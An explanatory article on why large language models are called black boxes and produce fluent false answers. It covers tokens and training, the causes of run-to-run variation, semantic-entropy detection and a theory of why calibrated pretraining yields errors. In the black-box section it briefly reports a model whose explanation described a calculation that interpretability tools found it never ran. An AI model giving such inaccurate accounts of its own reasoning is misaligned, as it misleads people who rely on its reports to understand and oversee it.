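# Large language models as black boxes, and why they produce plausible but false answers

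## How a language model is made, and what "black box" and "hallucination" mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by running the network over an enormous body of text, called the corpus. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all use such models. People use them to answer questions, summarise documents and write software. Most of the answers are fluent and many are correct, but some are false, and a false answer usually reads just like a true one.

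Both critics and developers call large language models "black boxes" and their false answers "hallucinations". Each term has several meanings, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the models work.

### From a sentence to the next token

Before a language model can continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is", software cuts the text into tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may be split into four or five. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The network replaces that number with a list of values, often several thousand long, which represents the token from then on.

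These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer first updates the values at each position using the values at earlier positions, so the values at "is" come to depend on "capital" and "Australia". It then transforms the values at each position separately. This design is called the transformer, and *The Price of Intelligence*, by Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, traces it to a 2017 paper by Ashish Vaswani and others. The values the network computes are its activations, and the numbers that govern the computation are its parameters, or weights. After training, the parameters stay the same for every user and question, but the network computes new activations for each text.

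At the last position the network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, then

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

which makes every probability positive and makes them all add up to one. For the Australian sentence the list might give 0.85 to "Canberra" and 0.10 to "Sydney", with the last 0.05 spread over everything else (the figures are only an illustration). The network's part ends there. A separate and much simpler piece of software picks one token from the list, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end.

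This basic loop does not revise tokens it has already produced. If it produces "Sydney", the network computes all later probabilities from a text in which Sydney is the capital. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Is the sky blue?" with "No" and then produces an elaborate justification. Many newer models write out pages of working before they answer and can reverse an earlier mistake there, but the same loop produces the reversal as additional text.

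### Pretraining and post-training

Before training, the parameters are random and so is the output. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the parameters so that the network assigns a higher probability to the corpus. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁) · P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) · … · P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

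For each token in the corpus, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. If the next token is "Canberra" and the network gave it a probability of 0.05, the penalty is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The program uses calculus to find which direction of change in each parameter would lower the penalty, then moves each parameter a very small step that way. If "Canberra" now gets 0.06, the penalty drops to about 2.8. The program repeats this across the corpus, and Russinovich and colleagues write that training typically involves billions of parameters and trillions of tokens. A model of that size cannot memorise everything in its training data. Its parameters hold an imperfect aggregate of the text, with no separate record of each fact that someone could look up.

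Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who wrote an online course about language models, compare this with training a program to tell cats from dogs. Somebody first has to label each photograph "cat" or "dog". Their *Hard to understand, harder to fix* explains that text doesn't need labelling, because the next word is already there to check the prediction against. This lets developers use so much of it.

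It also means that the training goal contains no label for true or false. The network receives only examples of fluent language, a point central to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). If the corpus sentence had ended in "Sydney", the same procedure would have raised the probability of "Sydney". The procedure also gives a physics journal no more weight than a conspiracy forum, unless developers filter the corpus or repeat parts of it. Russinovich and colleagues imagine a model trained on all physics papers at some point in the 1960s. It might have favoured the steady-state theory over the Big Bang, because few papers had yet reported the measurements of background radiation that already refuted the steady state.

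Pretraining does teach a model about the world, because a network cannot predict text well without picking up a great deal of accurate information. Writers overwhelmingly agree about Canberra, for example, so the probable continuation is also the correct one. But the accuracy is a by-product of agreement in the text, and we should expect less of it where the text is sparse or contradictory. Falsehoods in the corpus are also only part of the explanation for a model's false answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that pretraining creates a statistical pressure towards false statements even when every sentence in the corpus is true.

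A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper does. The later stages of training, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions followed by good responses. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. Developers also reward answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation. These ratings can take truth into account, but only so far as the people or programs doing the rating can recognise a falsehood. Post-training mostly adjusts the model's existing parameters and does not add a separate store of verified facts. Kalai and colleagues accept that post-training reduces false answers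 considerably, though even the strongest models they tested still produce some.

### Three meanings of "black box"

Engineers call a system a black box when they can see what goes in and what comes out but do not understand what happens in between. People who call language models black boxes may be complaining about secrecy, a lack of understanding, or unpredictable output.

Secrecy is the simplest of these. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the parameters or training text of their leading models, so an outsider can only send in a question and read the reply. A company could end this secrecy by releasing the files, and some companies release part of them. The Chinese company Alibaba, for example, lets anyone download the parameters of its model Qwen3-32B. Secrecy also limits what independent research can establish. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous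 blogger testingthewaters (2026) praises recent work on how openly available models work inside, but regrets that nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether its techniques apply to the laboratories' own models.

Releasing the files would not explain how the models work. The laboratories already have the files, yet Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page for the company's research into the insides of its models, opens with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, made the same admission in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that a video-game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose certain words or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He likens developing a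 model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions for growth but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

Anyone who holds a model's parameters can read every number in the network, record every activation, replay every step that led to an answer, and change one number to see what happens. Brain researchers have nothing like this access, and Amodei notes that it is much easier to collect data on artificial networks than on biological ones. But a complete list of the billions of multiplications that ended in "Sydney" does not explain the answer in a way a person could use. An information sheet from Anthropic compares the network's units, called neurons, to letters of the alphabet, which mostly mean nothing until they are combined. It adds that researchers do not know how this alphabet fits together.

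Some researchers now think this picture is too gloomy. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, of the research company Goodfire, argued that most neurons in modern models can be understood individually. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neuron "poles" examined have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He offers this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the thresholds chosen. Even if he is right, knowing what single neurons respond to is far from explaining an answer that a great many of them produce together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile turned from its old aim of fully understanding the mechanisms to research with nearer-term uses in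 safety.

How much is understood also depends on the question. OpenAI says that hallucinations are not a mysterious glitch and that the statistical mechanisms behind them are known. Bergstrom and West write that there is little ability to explain why models fabricate, "let alone how they settle upon the specific falsehoods they generate". The two sources disagree about whether fabrication in general can be explained, and the theory that Kalai and colleagues have since worked out supports OpenAI. Bergstrom and West's point about specific falsehoods is much harder to dismiss, because a theory can predict that a model will get many birthdays wrong without explaining why it gave one person the third of March.

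Fortune (2025) reports that some experts are not troubled by this ignorance, because human minds are opaque too and people still rely on one another. In an interview with VentureBeat, the researcher Sayash Kapoor warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without understanding its internals. He argued that society judges most technologies by whether they perform reliably. That seems right for deciding whether to deploy a model, since testers can measure how often it errs without examining its internals. Such tests are less help to a person who wants to know why the model produced a false statement about them or, in Amodei's example, to a lender in a country where the law requires reasons for a mortgage decision. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, because its explanation is also generated text. Fortune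 quotes the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson on a case in which a model's explanation described a calculation, but his team's tools found no evidence that the model had run it.

The remaining complaint, unpredictable output, has less to do with understanding the model than it first appears. Russinovich and colleagues describe a model that recalls a fact correctly in only 99 per cent of runs, or for only 99 per cent of the ways of phrasing the question. Understanding a system does not always make it predictable, since physicists understand how a die moves but cannot predict a throw. Conversely, a model may give the same false answer every time, with the random choice of tokens switched off, and still be just as hard to explain. Output can also vary without being wrong, as when ten runs give ten good wordings of one correct answer.

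### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. This definition follows OpenAI's, and Kalai and colleagues use nearly the same one. They asked three popular chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included a statement like "I don't know".

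Other writers define hallucination differently. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture by Adam Kalai, the term covers any false information that a model outputs, plausible or not. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include logical contradictions and material without a reliable basis. Russinovich and colleagues also include omissions. In one of their examples, a model summarises instructions for treating bacterial meningitis and gives the antibiotic and its dose correctly, but leaves out a second drug that lowers the risk of complications. The summary is dangerous, but it contains no hallucination by OpenAI's definition because it makes no false statement. Two studies can therefore correctly report very different hallucination rates for the same model.

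False statements also differ in whether they conflict with a source the model was given or with facts about the world. If the meningitis summary had said "every 24 hours" where the source had "every 12", anyone with the source could have found the mistake by comparing the two. In another of their examples, a model generates the claim that a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* shows grapefruit extract curing advanced pancreatic cancer. No such study exists, and the user has supplied no document to compare the claim with, so someone has to search the literature to expose it. An output can also fail in only one of these ways. A model that faithfully summarises a mistaken document repeats a falsehood, while one that corrects the document without saying so produces a true statement that departs from its source. Invented facts about the world are harder to catch, and the training goal,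 which includes no label for truth, explains them better than it explains departures from a source.

The term "hallucination" is older than ChatGPT. Before 2022, researchers in machine translation used it for output that was disconnected from the source sentence, and researchers in automatic summarisation used it for content that the source text did not support. After public chatbots arrived, people began using the term for false claims about the world in general, and the Cambridge Dictionary made it a word of the year, as *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* records.

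Many people dislike the term "hallucination". A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, but a language model answering a question about a birthday is not perceiving anything. Some prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented details, without intending to deceive. It describes the output better, though it still borrows from human psychology, and Lamba and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, calls the output "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. The paper objects that "hallucination" suggests a lapse in a system that normally tries to report the facts, when the same process produces both true and false answers. This describes pretraining well. It fits post-training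 less well, because developers reward some answers for being correct at that stage. How far those rewards make a model's output depend on the truth is an empirical question.

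## Why one question asked a thousand times gets different answers

In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, one of Alibaba's large open language models. They set the model's temperature to zero, which switches off the random choice of tokens, so the answers should have been identical. Their *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

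All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. The 992 answers later diverged from one another too. When the researchers replaced some of the code that does the network's arithmetic and ran the test again, all 1,000 answers were identical.

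The random choice of tokens explains much of the variation in a chatbot's answers in everyday use, but the Feynman answers varied without it.

### The random choice of tokens

Temperature is a number *T* that divides every score in the softmax formula:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the first token gets 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 per cent, and the second gets 27 per cent. At 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4 and 2, and the split becomes 88 to 12. At 2, it is 62 to 38. A lower temperature favours the leading token more strongly, but no temperature changes which token leads. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that software usually treats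 that setting as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

At any other setting, the software lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch of the line contains the number. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, then 0.40 gives the first token and 0.80 gives the second. The numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. Even this step is therefore repeatable in principle, and Hydari and Iqbal consider it imprecise to call the models themselves inherently random.

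A single draw can change the rest of the answer. Even if the most probable token had a probability of 99 per cent at every step, the chance of drawing it 100 times in a row would be only 37 per cent. Developers accept this variation partly because always taking the most probable token tends to produce repetitive text. They often exclude very improbable tokens, for example by drawing only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to 95 per cent.

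Users now have less control over temperature than they used to. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a request that sets one can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released a month later. Even where programmers can set the temperature to zero, Anthropic warns them that results "will not be fully deterministic". OpenAI let users fix the seed, but told them to expect only "mostly" identical outputs.

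### Rounding, and how busy the server is

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With only three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 would be 1,250, because the rest of 1,253.4 would not fit. This loss makes the order of addition matter. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all tiny.

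A network computes its activations by adding up long lists of products, so they too depend slightly on the order of addition. GPUs, the chips that run most large models, divide a sum among many cores, and the total can differ from run to run if a GPU adds the cores' contributions in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the code that runs a language model rarely adds numbers in order of arrival, and shows that a GPU can repeat one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same bits. The lab therefore disagrees with the common explanation that the order of addition changes because the cores finish in a different order each time. It quotes a version of that explanation from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025).

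According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling. A server processes requests from many users together, as a batch, to keep its chips busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with two cores and a request that needs the sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the request is alone, the program splits it so that both cores have work. One core computes *a* + *b*, the other computes *c* + *d*, and the program adds the two results. If four requests arrive together, the program gives each core whole requests, and the core adds each request's numbers from left to right. The totals would agree in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their last digits differ.

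No text passes from one user's request to another's. But someone asking about Feynman cannot see or control how many other people are using the server, so the variation looks random to them.

Usually the difference doesn't change the output, because the leading token is well ahead. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues at temperature zero, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run, but in another "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64. The two runs therefore continued with different words.

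The same researchers tested four models on mathematics and programming problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, with each model always choosing the most probable next token. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, or nearly three problems. The two models that do not write out such reasoning varied by less than 2 points on that contest. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed almost all of the variation. A modest difference between two published test scores may therefore be partly due to the machines that ran the tests.

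With Thinking Machines Lab's repair, the program adds up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Engineers call such code batch-invariant. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the repair within weeks. The repaired code is slower, because no single order is fastest for both a full batch and a nearly empty one. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repaired version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

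Zhao and colleagues later measured larger losses on big models, with a server's output falling by up to 74 per cent. Their alternative keeps the fast code but processes each user's prompt separately. While the model is generating answers, it also fills every batch to the same size with dummy entries so that the order of addition stays the same. They report 15 to 324 per cent more output than with batch-invariant code. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the loss of output may be why developers have mostly kept repeatable generation for debugging and verification. These methods work only if the type of GPU stays the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that gives identical results on different types of GPU by using only operations that they all round in the same way.

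Mixture-of-experts models can depend on the batch in another way. They send each token through only a few of their many parts, called "experts". *DiFR* (2025) notes that other users' tokens can affect which experts a token goes through, because each expert may have limited capacity. Qwen3-235B has this design, but its Feynman answers were all identical after the repair, so this effect evidently did not change them.

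### When the model itself changes

Someone who asks a question in June and again in October may be using two different models under the same name. Programmers can use the name "chat-latest" for whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI switched that name to a newer model in June, August and October 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI also fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images. It kept the models' names but advised developers who use images to repeat their tests.

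OpenAI announced those changes. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers also alter a model's parameters, safety rules or server software while keeping the same address for requests, and outsiders may have to detect the changes themselves. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 hosted model services every hour for more than four months, recording the probabilities for a single token each time. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them affecting models whose parameters anyone can download, where a customer might have expected nothing to change. The researchers had no list of real changes to check against, so the count is an estimate. Their method also needs token probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra does not supply.

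Chance also affects a model during training. Training starts from random parameters, and some methods add more randomness, for instance by setting randomly chosen activations to zero at each step. Two models trained on the same text from different starting values will have different parameters and may give different answers. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) describes using such differences as a sign that a question lies outside what the models learned well. Random starting values cannot make a finished model's answers vary from run to run, because its parameters no longer change. However, they may partly explain why a model tends to give one false answer rather than another equally plausible one.

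### A repeatable answer can still be false

Engineers can explain in detail how rounding made the Feynman answers vary, and they can prevent the variation. But neither the rounding nor the fix explains why the network scored "Queens" and "New York City" so closely at token 103.

Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, because it only makes the output follow the model's ranking more closely, and the ranking may be wrong. If the higher-scoring token in the earlier example, with scores of 2 and 1, is false, the software picks it 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent of the time at 0.5 and every time at zero. Someone who lowers the temperature in the hope of a more careful answer would therefore get the false one more often. If the higher-scoring token is true, lowering the temperature makes errors rarer, and setting it to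 zero removes them.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Some variation is still informative. If a chatbot gives three different birthdays for the same researcher, it probably has no good basis for any of them. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal, of the University of Oxford, published a method in *Nature* that uses this kind of disagreement to detect false answers. The method targets what they call confabulations, which are made-up answers that change when someone repeats the question with a different random seed.

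The method has to ignore harmless differences in wording. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". A program that compared the raw texts would count three competing answers. The Oxford researchers therefore measure disagreement between meanings, which they call semantic entropy. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), their research group's own account of the work, gives these steps:

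1. Sample several answers to the same question. About five are enough.
2. Compute the probability of each answer from the probabilities of its tokens, with an adjustment for length.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
4. Add up the probabilities within each group, scaled so that all the groups together make one.
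5. Compute the entropy of the groups, *H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*), where *p*(*c*) is the total for group *c*.

If a company does not reveal token probabilities, the share of answers in each group can be used instead. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, four of five answers agree and one contradicts them, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is about 0.50. If all five agree, the entropy is 0, and if all five mean different things, it is ln 5, or about 1.61. The user chooses a threshold and treats any question with entropy above it as one the model is likely to get wrong. A model that answers twice and abstains when the two answers disagree uses a cruder version of the same signal.

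The Oxford group tested the method on models of the time, including GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Falcon, with questions on subjects from general knowledge to mathematics and biology. The method separated right answers from wrong ones better than every other method they compared it with. Its weak point was deciding which answers meant the same thing. For a question about what encephalitis inflames, it grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", although the difference mattered there. For another question, it separated answers that gave a full date from those that gave only the year. OATML estimates that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

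Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the computation the method needs or to combine it with others. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reaches the same performance with 41 per cent fewer sampled answers on average. Kossen and others had already trained small programs, called probes, to estimate semantic entropy from a model's activations, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists newer detectors that also use internal states. The original method's performance depends heavily on the test. Researchers commonly report AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored 0.595, while a detector combining it with 30 other measures scored 0.825.

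Semantic entropy still cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." A model that has picked up a common misconception may repeat it in all five samples, giving an entropy of 0, the same as for a well-known truth.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions, drew 15 more answers to each question at a temperature of 0.5, and separated the errors that came back with the same meaning every time from those that varied. Across four models, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones. Scores can fall below 0.5 because a repeated error has almost no entropy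 by definition, while correct answers sometimes vary a little, so the false answers can look more certain than the true ones.

Tan and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers to the same question, but they repeated the same wrong answer about as often as smaller models, or slightly more often. If that also holds for today's much stronger models, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of their remaining errors. Tan and colleagues do not know why models repeat particular errors, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as possible causes.

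A related problem in long answers is that once a model has invented one claim, it can continue from it with little sign of uncertainty. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first invented claim in a run with those that immediately followed it. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower on the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them. A detector that works well on the first false claim may therefore miss many of those that follow.

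A second model can help catch repeated errors, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues fed one model's answer into another, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined it with a probe on the first model's. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the score on repeated errors in science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. The method should help less with a falsehood so widespread that both models learned it from their training text.

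## Why a birthday missing from the training text gets invented

In May 2025 Adam Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday. They told it to reply only if it knew, and with just a day and a month. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn, according to OpenAI's preprint. The researchers also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, and the years they gave (2002, 2005 and 2007) were also wrong, as Kalai finished it in 2001.

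If the birthday was rare in the training text or missing from it, the model's failure to produce it is unsurprising. It is harder to explain why the model gave a date at all when it had an easy chance to abstain. Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation that begins with pretraining.

### Models that never make a mistake

The theory assumes that every statement in the training text is true. Real text contains falsehoods, which the researchers expect would only raise the error rate.

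It is easy to describe language models that make no errors. One answers "I don't know" to every question. Another picks a training document at random and recites it word for word. A third assigns every text the exact probability with which it occurs in true writing, though learning those probabilities would take an impossible amount of data. Any proof that pretrained models make errors must therefore rely on some property of pretraining that rules these models out.

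### Writing is at least as hard as judging

Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. They argue that a model that writes only valid statements must in effect have separated the valid ones from the rest. If the model's probabilities are a poor guide to which statements are valid, it will generate errors too.

To make this exact, they split a set of plausible statements into the valid ones, *V*, and the errors, *E*. They then imagine a test in which half the items are statements drawn from the same source as the training text, all of them valid, and half are errors picked at random from *E*. A program called a classifier has to label each item "valid" or "error". The researchers build this classifier from the language model, with no further training. It labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above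 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and an error otherwise.

Theorem 1 connects the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
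- δ measures miscalibration at one threshold. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the source of the training text.

In a simple example, a model has no information about one person's birthday and cannot abstain. It gives each of the 365 possible dates, one valid and 364 wrong, a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It classifies the wrong dates correctly but misclassifies the true one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the model's error rate is therefore at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

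The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier labels a wrong date valid, the model gives that date a probability above 1/|*E*|. The date makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. If the classifier labels a true statement an error, the model gives that statement very little probability. A calibrated model must still give low-probability statements, as a group, their proper share of the total probability. If the true ones receive little of that share, false ones must receive the rest.

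### Why next-token training leads to calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance, and likewise for every other percentage. Theorem 1 requires a much weaker form of calibration, because δ compares the model with the text at a single threshold.

Pretraining tends to make δ small because a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text raises the training penalty. Suppose that statements above the threshold make up 60 per cent of the training text, but the model gives them a total probability of 70 per cent, so that δ is 0.1. Scaling their probabilities down to a total of 60 per cent, and the others up to 40 per cent, lowers the average penalty by about 0.02. Pretraining should easily make this change. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the penalty under this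 rescaling. If training has reached a point where no small change lowers the penalty, and the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment, δ should be close to zero.

A model can be calibrated with little information. The model that gave every date a probability of 1/365 had a δ of zero, though it had no information about the person.

A model that always outputs "I don't know" fails this requirement badly. If the training text always states the birthday, the model puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the text, so δ is 1. The right-hand side of Theorem 1 is then below zero, which is consistent with the model making no errors. But the model gives the actual text a probability of zero, which makes the training penalty infinite, so pretraining would quickly change the model.

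Adding many more examples of "I don't know" to the corpus wouldn't by itself solve the problem, because the theory already allows for text with plenty of them. A calibrated model abstains on a question about as often as the writers did, and those abstentions reflect what the writers didn't know, rather than what the model hasn't learned. Someone who writes an obituary, for example, usually has the date of birth to hand and so has little reason to write "I don't know."

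There is good evidence that pretrained models are calibrated in related senses. A chart reprinted in OpenAI's preprint shows that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple studied whole answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They grouped sampled answers by meaning, as the semantic entropy method does, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, so that answers with 70 per cent confidence were right about 70 per cent of the time. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, and neither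 were pretrained models that wrote out their reasoning first.

This supports the theory but doesn't measure δ directly. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish four kinds of miscalibration, including a failure of samples to match a given distribution and a failure of confidence to reflect correctness. δ is closer to the first, while the Apple team measured the second. But the Apple team explains why calibration appears in much the same way as Kalai. If a simple correction would lower the penalty, pretraining should already have made it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove one step of that argument fully and support the others with weaker theorems and experiments.

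### Estimating what the text leaves out

Theorem 1 is of little use until we know how often the classifier errs. For birthdays, that depends on how many are missing from the training text, since no rule connects one person's birthday with another's. Spelling is different because a model can learn to spell an unfamiliar word from thousands of others.

Nobody can directly count the birthdays missing from a text, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly the share of observations so far that are of things seen exactly once. For example, a small corpus might mention birthdays ten times, with Albert Einstein's appearing five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. Turing's method then gives a 2 in 10 chance that the next mention will be about someone new. The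 reason is that if we remove one of the ten mentions at random and treat it as the next to arrive, it will be about someone absent from the other nine only if that person's birthday was mentioned once.

Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once, ignoring abstentions. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*. Because the rate is a share of mentions, it is only 20 per cent in the small corpus, even though two of the four people are singletons.

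Theorem 3 covers what the researchers call arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list and independently of every other question's answer. The training text either gives that answer, always in the same format, or abstains. People later ask the model questions with the same frequencies as in the training text. Under these conditions, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

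err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364.

The proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, treats a birthday missing from the training text as if it were drawn after training, since nothing about the finished model can depend on it. On such questions the classifier can do no better on average than a coin toss, so its error rate is at least half the probability of meeting a missing fact. Theorem 1 doubles this bound. Turing's estimate then lets the researchers replace the unknown probability with the singleton rate, which anyone with the training text could count. The √*N* term allows for chance variation in the sample.

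Suppose the singleton rate is 20 per cent. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the rest depends on the number of examples:

| Training examples, *N* | (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* | Lower bound on the error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | −0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.18 |

With a hundred million examples, the model's rate of false answers is at least 18 per cent minus δ. With ten thousand, the bound is negative, which makes it useless because an error rate can't be below zero. The bound becomes positive at about 330,000 examples. A model trained on less text may well make just as many errors, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

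In the second half of Theorem 3, Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen, even once. For a question it has never seen answered, the model abstains as often as the text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With a hundred million examples, its error rate would be at most about 20.1 per cent, so the lower bound is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

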